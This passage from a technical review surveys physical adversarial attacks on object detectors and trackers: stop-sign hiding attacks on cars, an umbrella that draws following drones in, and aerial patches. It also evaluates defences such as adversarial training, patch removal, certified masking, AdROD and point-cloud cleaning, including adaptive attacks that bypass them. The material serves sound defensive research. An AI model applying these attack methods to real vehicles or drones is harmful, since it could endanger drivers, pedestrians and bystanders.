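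With this memory, a car needs to recognise a sign only once. Suppose it has m separate opportunities to do so on its way to the sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₘ. If the opportunities are independent, the chance of success for the whole approach is:

hiding: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ
appearing: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ)

A hiding attack must work at every opportunity, so one that works 90% of the time at each has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of succeeding over ten opportunities. An appearing attack needs to work only once, so even one that works 10% of the time at each has a 65% chance over the same ten. To hide the sign on 90% of approaches, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99% at each opportunity.

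Real opportunities aren't independent, because a pattern that works at 20 metres will probably also work at 19. Hiding attacks therefore succeed more often than calculated here, and appearing attacks less often. If all ten opportunities had the same outcome, the rates would return to 90% for hiding attacks and 10% for appearing attacks.

Wang and colleagues used the same reasoning to reassess the three hiding attacks on the YOLO versions they were designed for. They measured the attacks' success in 5-metre steps up to 30 metres, then estimated the result for a car with sign memory travelling at 25 to 35 mph.

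| Attack | Detector | Average success per frame (%) | Estimated success with memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLOv2 | 56.8 | 6.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 87.1 | 45.1 |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLOv5 | 47.5 | 5.2 |

A hiding attack can fail because of a single stretch where it works poorly. Eykholt and colleagues' pattern hid the sign in practically every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Appearing attacks benefit from the same effect. In single frames, Zhao and colleagues' appearing attack on YOLOv3 was only about a third as successful as their hiding attack, but with memory its estimated success was 87.6%, nearly twice that of the hiding attack. Nesting one pattern inside another, which extends an appearing attack's range, added 22 percentage points per frame but less than 2 points with memory, because the poster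 without nesting already reached 98.2%.

The estimates depend heavily on how quickly a car can memorise a sign. The experiment showed only that one second is enough. At 30 mph, a car covers 30 metres in 2.2 seconds, which gives it about two chances to memorise a sign if that takes a full second and about 45 if it takes a twentieth of a second. The published estimates average over this range.

A late detection also counts as a failed attack. At 30 mph, a car needs about 13 metres to stop even under hard braking, so it will overshoot a stop sign that it first detects from 8 metres away. For a car that has to stop, the danger from a hiding attack is therefore between the values in the two columns.

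Memory can't explain all the results on the production cars, because C1 resisted all six patterns without it and C2, the only car fooled, had it. The slow speed may have helped the cars resist, since a car at 5 mph takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres and has many chances to recognise a sign. Maps can't have helped, because no map would show a temporary sign on a car park roof. The researchers tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so the prediction that appearing attacks would work better is untested.

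### Altered speed limits at road speed

An older experiment had a higher success rate. For *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues drove an unnamed production car past altered speed limit signs on a test track in Israel, at 30 to 70 km/h and in changing daylight. They read the car's recognition results from its internal data network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those did so on almost every lap.

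The 40% applies only to signs chosen through a long selection. The researchers, from the automotive supplier Harman, began with about 1,500 altered signs, made using classifiers they had trained themselves. They showed the signs on a television screen to a camera 7 to 15 metres away and ran a different classifier on the images. It misclassified about 100 of the signs from more than 90% of the viewpoints where it classified the original correctly. The team then picked a smaller set by hand to print. Before the experiment, they had expected fewer than 5% of their signs to transfer to the car.

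The two studies also defined success differently. Morgulis and colleagues wanted the car to read a wrong speed, so they counted an ignored sign as a failure, whereas in the 2024 study it would have been a successful hiding attack. They did count it as a success when the sign-recognition system froze for about a minute, which they had not expected and could not explain. The 40% and the 6.67% are therefore not comparable, but in both studies a few patterns worked reliably on a particular car and most didn't work at all.

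Attacks on production cars have targeted more than sign recognition. According to Morgulis and colleagues, Tencent's Keen Security Lab set off a Tesla's automatic wipers in 2019 by showing its camera a noise pattern on a screen. The lab also created a false lane with stickers on the ground, though it had not shown this in real driving conditions.

### Drones that follow a person

A drone that follows a person can have much less software between its camera and its motors than a self-driving car. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploits this with a printed umbrella. The drone's tracker stores a picture of the person at the start, then looks for the best match in each new frame and draws a box around it. The flight software steers the drone to keep that box centred and at its original size. When the person points the umbrella at the drone, the pattern makes the tracker draw its box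 around a small part of the umbrella. Because the box has shrunk, the drone flies closer, as it would if the person had moved away.

If the box covers a fraction r of the umbrella's height, and the umbrella is λ times as tall as the person, a drone that started at distance d₀ should stop at:

d = λ · r · d₀

If a person is 1.8 metres tall, an umbrella is 1.2 metres across and the drone is 12 metres away, shrinking the box to 30% of the umbrella should make the drone approach to (1.2 ÷ 1.8) × 0.3 × 12 = 2.4 metres. To pull the drone closer still, the pattern must shrink the box further as the umbrella fills more of the image, so the researchers optimised some patterns over a simulated approach.

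The umbrella creates a feedback loop because each wrong movement changes the next image. Xu, Han and colleagues describe other such loops in an earlier review also titled *SoK*. For example, false motion readings can make a camera's motion compensation blur the image, which may cause a detector to mislabel an object.

Xie and colleagues first tested the umbrellas on a drone they had built, using trackers whose weights they knew. For safety, someone carried the drone forward by hand until the tracker's box regained its original size. With patterns optimised for the approach, the drone came within half a metre of the umbrella from all seven starting distances, which ranged from 6 to 12 metres. Other patterns never brought it that close. They also report a 100% success rate for getting within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but this means little because several runs started inside that range.

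The researchers then made ten real flights with each of three commercial drones, without access to their software.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m (%) | Within 6 m (%) | Within 0.5 m (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 60 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 80 |

The researchers caught a Mini 4 Pro with a net gun and knocked down a HoverAir with the umbrella. Screen recordings from the Mini 4 Pro showed its box locking onto a small part of the pattern, which supports the explanation. But only one of the umbrellas fooled the commercial drones. Its pattern resembled a standing person and came from the simpler method, without the simulated approach. In digital tests, that method averaged 33.9%, slightly less than an umbrella carrying a photograph of the tracked person, at 36.0%. The flight results include no such photograph,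 so it is unclear how much the optimisation contributed.

Xie and colleagues set out to fool MixFormer, a transformer, and three versions of an older tracker called SiamRPN. None of these is a YOLO model, and the networks in the commercial drones are unknown. A drone that judges distance by the size of a YOLO box could make the same mistake, but an attacker would need a pattern that shrinks the box without stopping YOLO from detecting the person.

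### Patches seen from the air

YOLO appears more often in studies of drones that look down at vehicles or aircraft. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes a patch by den Hollander and colleagues against YOLOv2 trained on aerial images, and printed patches that Du and colleagues placed on or near their targets in different light. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) studies attacks on YOLO in drone images and criticises earlier work on patches meant to hide aircraft for never testing them in the real world.

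Attacking a drone with a patch gets harder as the drone flies higher, because the patch covers fewer pixels in the camera image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a patch 1 metre wide spans 20 pixels from 50 metres up and 10 pixels from 100 metres. In 2024, *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* still described research on attacking drones as in its infancy.

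Even a successful patch of this kind may not change how the drone flies. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) cites an earlier attack on a drone's bridge-inspection network, whose output did not affect the controls. The paper's own attack aims to steer the drone by optimising both a patch and the positions where it should appear in the camera image. This requires the weights of the network it targets.

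### Attacks outside research

All the attacks on cars and drones described in this section were tests by researchers. The car tests took place on a closed track or an empty roof, and the only crashes were drone crashes in the umbrella experiments. None of these studies documents a crash or an attack by anyone else. That is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because the studies were not designed to examine accident records, and the 2025 review of sensor attacks searched academic publications. An investigator could also easily overlook such an attack, since a driver-assistance system that misses a stop sign because of a sticker looks much like one that misses it because of glare.

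## Defences for image and point networks

Limiting the number of candidate boxes protects YOLO's speed, and occlusion checks such as CARLO catch some fake cars made of laser points. Other defences try to protect the network's output itself by retraining the network, cleaning its input, or combining the outputs of many slightly different runs.

### Attackers who know the defence

Suppose a cleaning step D alters every input before it reaches the network. An attack that ignores D looks for a change δ that increases L(θ, x + δ, y). An adaptive attack includes the defence in the loss:

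maximise L(θ, D(x + δ), y) over all δ in S

If the defence D is random, the attacker can average the loss over many random draws, as expectation over transformation does for views of a printed sign. If D has no useful gradient because it deletes or rounds something, the attacker can often compute gradients through a smooth approximation of D instead.

Testing a defence against old attacks shows only whether those attacks have the property that the defence removes. Outlier removal, for example, stopped most of the 2018 attacks on PointNet but few of those that slide points along the surface. According to *DetectorGuard* (2021), the first two defences of image classifiers against adversarial patches are both vulnerable to an attacker who knows how they work. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* and found that adaptive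 attacks can largely bypass existing ones. Defences with random or complex models held up relatively well.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training procedure:

minimise E[max L(θ, x + δ, y)] over the weights θ, with the maximum over all δ in S

For each batch of training examples, adversarial training uses an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for the most damaging permitted changes, then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered examples. Because the weights change, the next batch needs a new attack. The search makes training several times slower but does not slow the finished network. Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained network resisted changes that made an ordinary one almost useless, but the training offers no such protection against changes outside the permitted set.

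Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2025) compared several defences on YOLOv8 and on Supercombo, the network openpilot uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead. They retrained the networks on images attacked in advance, without computing new attacks as the weights changed. The table shows YOLOv8's recall for stop signs. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and RP2 is a sticker attack on road signs. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels around it, and diffusion repair uses an image generator to rebuild a clean picture.

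| Attack | No defence (%) | Median blurring (%) | Training on all four attacks (%) | Diffusion repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 63.1 | 89.9 | 96.7 | 98.0 |
| One gradient step | 61.0 | 75.0 | 95.2 | 94.0 |
| Auto-PGD | 89.3 | 94.8 | 97.6 | 99.3 |
| RP2 | 83.8 | 83.6 | 89.0 | 90.0 |

The table uses recall because the mAP scores published for the retrained networks are lower than their precision and recall would allow.

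Training on one attack did not always help against another. After training on the RP2 attack alone, YOLOv8 detected 60.4% of the signs altered by one gradient step, no more than before, and its precision fell from 89.7% to 67.0%.

These results are little evidence of how well the defended networks would resist a determined attacker. Random noise hid more signs than Auto-PGD, which is normally much stronger, so the attacks were probably poorly matched or poorly optimised. Training on noise alone also raised recall against the one-step attack to 93.7%, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had found noise training nearly useless. Chen and colleagues report no attack optimised against the defended networks.

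On Supercombo, the Auto-PGD attack caused an average distance error of 34.5 metres for cars less than 20 metres away. Training on mixed attacks reduced this error to 5.8 metres, and diffusion repair reduced it to 5.0. But when the images contained random noise instead of an attack, the retrained network underestimated distances of 60 to 80 metres by an average of 43 metres. A car 70 metres ahead would seem 27 metres away, which could trigger needless braking. Diffusion repair takes one to two seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres, while simple image processing takes about 20 milliseconds.

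### Finding and removing patches

A patch covers a limited area, so software can try to find it and blank it out before object detection. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a network trained to outline patches, and NAPGuard uses a detector trained to draw boxes around them. NutNet uses a generative model to find regions that don't fit the distribution of ordinary images.

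Zheng and colleagues tested such defences on 94,000 images with 94 types of patch. The table shows the average precision for detecting people, averaged over hiding attacks made with each undefended detector's weights.

| Defence | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | YOLOv7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 28.4 | 46.0 | 65.1 |
| SAC | 52.1 | 72.9 | 64.9 | 74.2 |
| LGS | 63.0 | 85.1 | 72.5 | 72.7 |
| NAPGuard | 64.8 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 77.7 |
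| NutNet | 68.7 | 85.4 | 80.9 | 63.7 |

NutNet had the best average score across the 11 detectors tested, but it slightly lowered YOLOv7's score. NutNet took about 71 milliseconds per image and SAC took 44, while PAD, another of the most effective defences, took around 30 seconds. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, so accuracy at locating patches is a poor substitute for measuring object detection directly.

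Patches that look like natural pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon, are harder to remove. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the patches' resemblance to ordinary image data rather than to a lack of fine detail. Retraining existing defences on the new, more varied patches raised average precision by 15.1 points.

A defence can also fail completely on an unfamiliar attack. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), a paper on detecting patches, measured defences by F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. In its tests, SAC scored 0.996 in one on YOLOv8 and 0 in another on YOLOR, a related detector.

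### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) obtains such a proof for hiding attacks by covering parts of the image. It draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines. For each line, it blanks out the image on one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps the sides. It discards boxes that duplicate a detection from the full image, merges the rest and adds them to the output.

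Suppose a patch hangs on a wall to the left of a pedestrian. Masking everything to the left of a vertical line between them removes the patch and leaves the whole pedestrian visible, so the patch cannot influence detection in that masked image. If the patch is on the pedestrian's chest, any such mask that covers the whole patch also covers part of the pedestrian, and the detector has to recognise what remains.

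The certificate applies to one object and one set of possible patches. It guarantees that the output will include a box with the correct class for which:

area shared with the true box / area of the true box > T

The threshold T lies between 0 and 1. The guarantee holds for every pattern inside the patch, including one designed by an attacker who knows the defence. The box may still be inaccurate, since one much larger than the pedestrian would also satisfy the condition, and false detections can still occur elsewhere.

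Xiang and colleagues consider sets of patches that include a single square covering 2% of the image's pixels, anywhere over the object, and a single rectangle covering 1%, anywhere far from it. In a 640 × 640 image, 1% is 4,096 pixels, or a square 64 pixels wide. Lee and Kolter's patch against YOLOv3 covered 4% to 8%, so these certificates would not apply to it.

The earlier DetectorGuard certified only about 30% of the objects in PASCAL VOC and 10% of those in COCO, even when the attacker was limited to a 1% patch far from the object. ObjectSeeker certified two to six times as many, depending on the test, and lost only about one percentage point of performance on ordinary images. Computing a certificate requires the object's true bounding box, so these percentages describe labelled test images. A car on the road can run the defence but can't determine whether the pedestrian ahead is one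 of the certifiable objects.

### AdROD: new detectors for every frame

An attacker who optimises a patch in advance needs to know which network will see it. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, therefore generate new detectors for every frame. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, turns random numbers into changes to a small YOLO model:

θ′ = θ + BA

Here θ is a layer's original weight matrix, and B and A are thin matrices whose product has the same size as θ. A 256 × 256 weight matrix has 65,536 entries, but with a rank of 4, B and A together have only 2 × 4 × 256 = 2,048. This reduced the hypernetwork from 635 million parameters to about 10 million.

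The same random numbers also determine how AdROD shuffles the pixels within each 4 × 4 block of the image. The shuffling breaks up the patch's pattern, but each generated detector has learned to process images shuffled in its own way. Training uses no attacked images.

One version, AdROD-I, runs ten generated detectors on every frame. A patch seldom suppresses all ten equally, so their objectness scores tend to vary more for a hidden object than for an ordinary false detection. AdROD-I keeps some low-confidence boxes where the scores vary most and merges the result with the original detector's output.

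The table compares AdROD-I with the other families of defence on digitally applied patches. None of these attacks was adapted to the defences. Adversarial training used only patches on stop signs.

| Defence | Stop sign, attack success (%) | Person, square patch (%) | Person, rectangular patch (%) | Car (%) | mAP without attack | Time relative to YOLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 58.7 | 68.5 | 86.8 | 56.2 | 1.0 |
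| LGS | 52.1 | 29.8 | 56.3 | 66.7 | 47.2 | 1.1 |
| SAC | 72.8 | 12.4 | 63.5 | 53.4 | 55.8 | 5.6 |
| ObjectSeeker | 65.1 | 33.6 | 52.4 | 87.3 | 55.7 | 96.6 |
| Adversarial training | 19.0 | 64.6 | 67.6 | 50.4 | 53.9 | 1.0 |
| AdROD-I | 19.5 | 8.8 | 17.2 | 28.8 | 54.1 | 13.1 |

Adversarial training worked as well as AdROD on the stop signs it had trained on but gave almost no protection when the target was a person. SAC, which mainly targets square patches with fine detail, worked against a square patch on a person but not a rectangular one. LGS is also weak against smooth patches, which attackers already use because they survive printing. With a smooth stop-sign patch, LGS raised the attack's success rate from 37.5% to 41.4%.

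ObjectSeeker's poor results are consistent with its certificate, because the patches overlapped the objects, not every object can be certified, and Wu and colleagues also counted badly placed boxes as successful attacks.

In the adaptive tests, the attacker knew everything about AdROD except the random numbers used in each frame. The success rate on stop signs rose from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. This is encouraging, but a better attack would probably succeed more often. When the attacker optimised the patch on ten generated detectors instead of two, the success rate fell to between 15% and 18%, below that of a patch made without knowledge of AdROD. An attacker with more information could always reuse the simpler patch, so the search for a better one must have worked poorly.

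AdROD-I processed only 5.4 frames per second on a Jetson AGX Xavier. At that rate, a car moving at 50 km/h travels 2.6 metres between frames. AdROD-II saves time by running the generated detectors only after a tracked object has vanished abruptly and stayed missing for three frames. It adds 3% to YOLO's running time in normal operation and averages 13.9 frames per second under attack.

AdROD-II depends on YOLO detecting the object at least once. In an outdoor test with a printed patch, YOLO could still detect the stop sign from beyond 12 metres, and AdROD-II reduced the attack's average success rate to 5.8%. A pattern like Zhao and colleagues', which works best at a distance, could delay that first detection. A car with sign memory might need only the first detection.

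AdROD was less effective in recordings from a vehicle at 20 km/h, where the success rate of a high-resolution patch fell from 75.9% to 31.0% with AdROD-I and 34.5% with AdROD-II. Yet in a driving simulator, where the car needed three detections within a short time before braking, it missed no stops with either version at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, it did miss stops with AdROD-II, but rarely. AdROD doesn't address appearing attacks.

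### Cleaning point clouds

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) deletes points that are unusually far from their neighbours. For each point i, it computes the mean distance dᵢ to the k nearest points, then the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these values over the whole cloud. It deletes point i if:

dᵢ > μ + α · σ

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) deletes a point if d, its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours, exceeds μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of d across the cloud. Ji and colleagues used k = 2 and α = 1.1. Suppose five points in a ten-point cloud have d = 0.03, four have d = 0.05, and one, which an attacker has pulled off the surface, has d = 0.20. Then μ is 0.055 and σ is about 0.049, so the threshold is about 0.109 and SOR deletes the last point. If the attacker instead slides that point along the surface so that its d is 0.05, μ is 0.04, σ is 0.01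 and the threshold is 0.051, so SOR deletes nothing.

After SOR, DUP-Net uses a network called PU-Net to generate additional points that fill in the surface. IF-Defense repeatedly moves the points to fit a surface that another network has reconstructed.

*APC* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on pairs of clean and attacked clouds to compute a corrective shift for every point. After SOR, the software adds each shift to the point's coordinates. The loss is lower when the repaired cloud lies close to the clean one, produces similar features in the classifier and receives the correct label. The table shows PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 with each method.

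| Defence | Added points (%) | Moved points (%) | HiT (%) | Deleted points (%) | AdvPC (%) | No attack (%) | Seconds per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 36.1 | 0.0 | 87.6 | – |
| SOR | 80.9 | 85.4 | 16.7 | 38.6 | 44.7 | 86.3 | – |
| DUP-Net | 82.4 | 84.8 | 31.1 | 44.6 | 69.3 | 85.5 | 0.3 |
| IF-Defense | 84.2 | 84.2 | 83.6 | 58.3 | 79.2 | 84.8 | 3.2 |
| APC | 86.4 | 86.6 | 85.9 | 79.4 | 81.5 | 86.6 | 0.002 |

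Statistical outlier removal (SOR) eliminates nearly all the effect of older attacks that add or move points, but three other attacks remain largely effective against it. HiT hides its changes in geometrically complex parts of the object, where uneven spacing stands out less. Deletion leaves no stray points to remove, and SOR can't restore the missing ones. AdvPC optimises its changes using an autoencoder, which probably makes them more likely to resemble a natural shape.

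Defences that rebuild the surface of a point cloud can lower accuracy more than an attack does. DUP-Net reduced DGCNN's accuracy on clean ModelNet40 objects from 90.1% to 54.2%, perhaps because it adds points, which changes the relations between neighbouring points that DGCNN relies on. On clean ScanObjectNN scans, IF-Defense reduced PointNet's accuracy from 80.4% to 43.3%.

APC avoids these losses and also works with networks it wasn't trained for. With a copy of APC trained with PointNet, DGCNN averaged 81.5% accuracy under attack. Training on several attacks mattered here too, as copies trained on only one averaged 86.2% against that attack and 74.8% against others. But the attacks in the main tests targeted the classifiers without APC in front. APC is itself a neural network, so an adaptive attacker could compute gradients through it.

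*PWAVEP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cleans a point cloud without training another network. It connects each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and treats the coordinates as signals on this graph. Gradual changes across the object are low-frequency, while differences between close neighbours are high-frequency. PWAVEP scores each point by how strongly its high-frequency components affect the classifier's loss and by how unusual its spacing is. It then deletes the highest-scoring 1% of points and smooths the next 9% by filtering out the most influential frequency band.

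Under five attacks designed to be hard to notice, PointNet averaged 76.6% accuracy on ModelNet40 with PWAVEP and 66.0% with statistical outlier removal (SOR). A plain filter that removed all high frequencies reached 71.9%, so about half of PWAVEP's gain over SOR doesn't require its more selective procedure. Accuracy on clean clouds fell by about one percentage point.

Li and colleagues argue that attackers favour high frequencies because changes there are less noticeable. An attacker who knows about PWAVEP could choose low frequencies instead, as the 2022 attack AOF does. AOF is not among the five attacks.

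Comparisons between papers are also unreliable. Under HiT, PointNet with SOR reached 16.7% in Jung and colleagues' tests and 59.6% in Li and colleagues', although both used ModelNet40. This 43-point difference is about four times PWAVEP's average advantage over SOR.

### Training and certifying point networks

In 2023 Ji and colleagues combined statistical outlier removal, surface reconstruction and hybrid training. Hybrid training divides the examples of each class into equal groups and applies a different attack to each group, so that the network learns from added, removed and moved points. Across eight networks and 11 attacks, average accuracy rose from 67.1% without a defence to 79.4% with hybrid training alone and 83.5% with all three methods. The attackers made their examples on a substitute PointNet and didn't know the defence, so these results are a baseline for transfer attacks and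 don't show whether the defence would withstand adaptive attacks.

A newer method trains without attacks. Alonso, Li and Li (2026), in *Beyond Defenses*, give the network extra information about the curvature and spacing around each point. They also compare its outputs for a cloud X and a slightly rotated, jittered copy X′, and add a term to the loss:

difference between the two outputs / (difference in local geometry + ε)

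ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is large when the answer changes although the shape has barely changed. This manifold-aligned regularisation makes training 2 to 2.5 times slower than usual, but it is still about twice as fast as adversarial training with PGD. The table shows PointNet's accuracy averaged over eight attacks.

| Training | ModelNet40 (%) | ModelNet40 with SOR (%) | ScanObjectNN (%) | ScanObjectNN with SOR (%) |
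|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.9 | 63.5 | 17.7 | 33.8 |
| Adversarial | 44.2 | 68.2 | 20.7 | 38.7 |
| Manifold-aligned | 53.1 | 69.8 | 22.8 | 31.3 |

The new training clearly helped on computer-made shapes. On real scans the gain was small, and with SOR, accuracy was lower than after ordinary training. Under one common form of PGD, the retrained PointNet labelled only 6.0% of the real scans correctly.

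A third approach certifies the answer by voting. PointGuard, a 2021 method by Liu, Jia and Gong, classifies many random subsets of a cloud and returns the most common label. For example, a cloud of six points contains 15 pairs, and a network might label 13 of them "car" and two "bush". Each point belongs to five pairs, so an attacker who moves one point can change at most five votes. At worst, "car" still wins by 8 to 7, wherever the point goes. Moving two points affects nine pairs, and "car" could lose by 4 to 11, so the certificate covers only one moved point.

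The same reasoning works for larger clouds. If the network classifies 80% of all 16-point subsets of a 1,024-point cloud as "car" and 20% as "bush", the majority vote is certain to remain "car" as long as fewer than 30% of the subsets contain a moved point, which is true for up to 22 moved points. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the software samples some, and the guarantee holds with a stated statistical confidence. Jung and colleagues report that such methods need 100 to 10,000 passes through the network and additional training. A certificate for 22 points would not protect against a laser attack that removes nearly all of a car's points.

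### From images to points, within the time available

Voting over subsets of points and masking half an image both rely on some of the resulting inputs containing nothing the attacker has changed. This suits points better in one respect, because PointNet lost only a few percentage points of accuracy when half of an object's points were missing at random, whereas hiding half of an image may hide the whole object. But a single mask can cover a patch, while altered points can be anywhere in a cloud.

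An earlier defence for LiDAR detectors relied only on random networks with generated weights. Wu and colleagues found that generated weights alone were insufficient against patches in camera images. They reduced the attack's success rate on stop signs from 72.8% to 61.3%, while pixel shuffling with retraining reduced it to 49.8% and the two methods together reduced it to 19.5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that generated weights work less well against patches because a patch corrupts the features of the object itself, whereas laser attacks often leave most of a car's shape intact.

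Many of these methods are too slow for a vehicle, where a camera running at 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each image. YOLO alone takes about 15 milliseconds per image on the Jetson. ObjectSeeker multiplies the running time by 96.6, which would bring it to about 1.4 seconds, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 20 metres. Adversarial training adds nothing to the running time, and AdROD-II adds little until an object vanishes.

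A point-cloud purifier has to run once for every object. An average nuScenes scene has 35 objects. At the published speeds, purifying them one after another would take APC 0.07 seconds, DUP-Net more than ten seconds and IF-Defense nearly two minutes. Processing several objects at once would shorten these times, but a drone's small computer would lengthen them.
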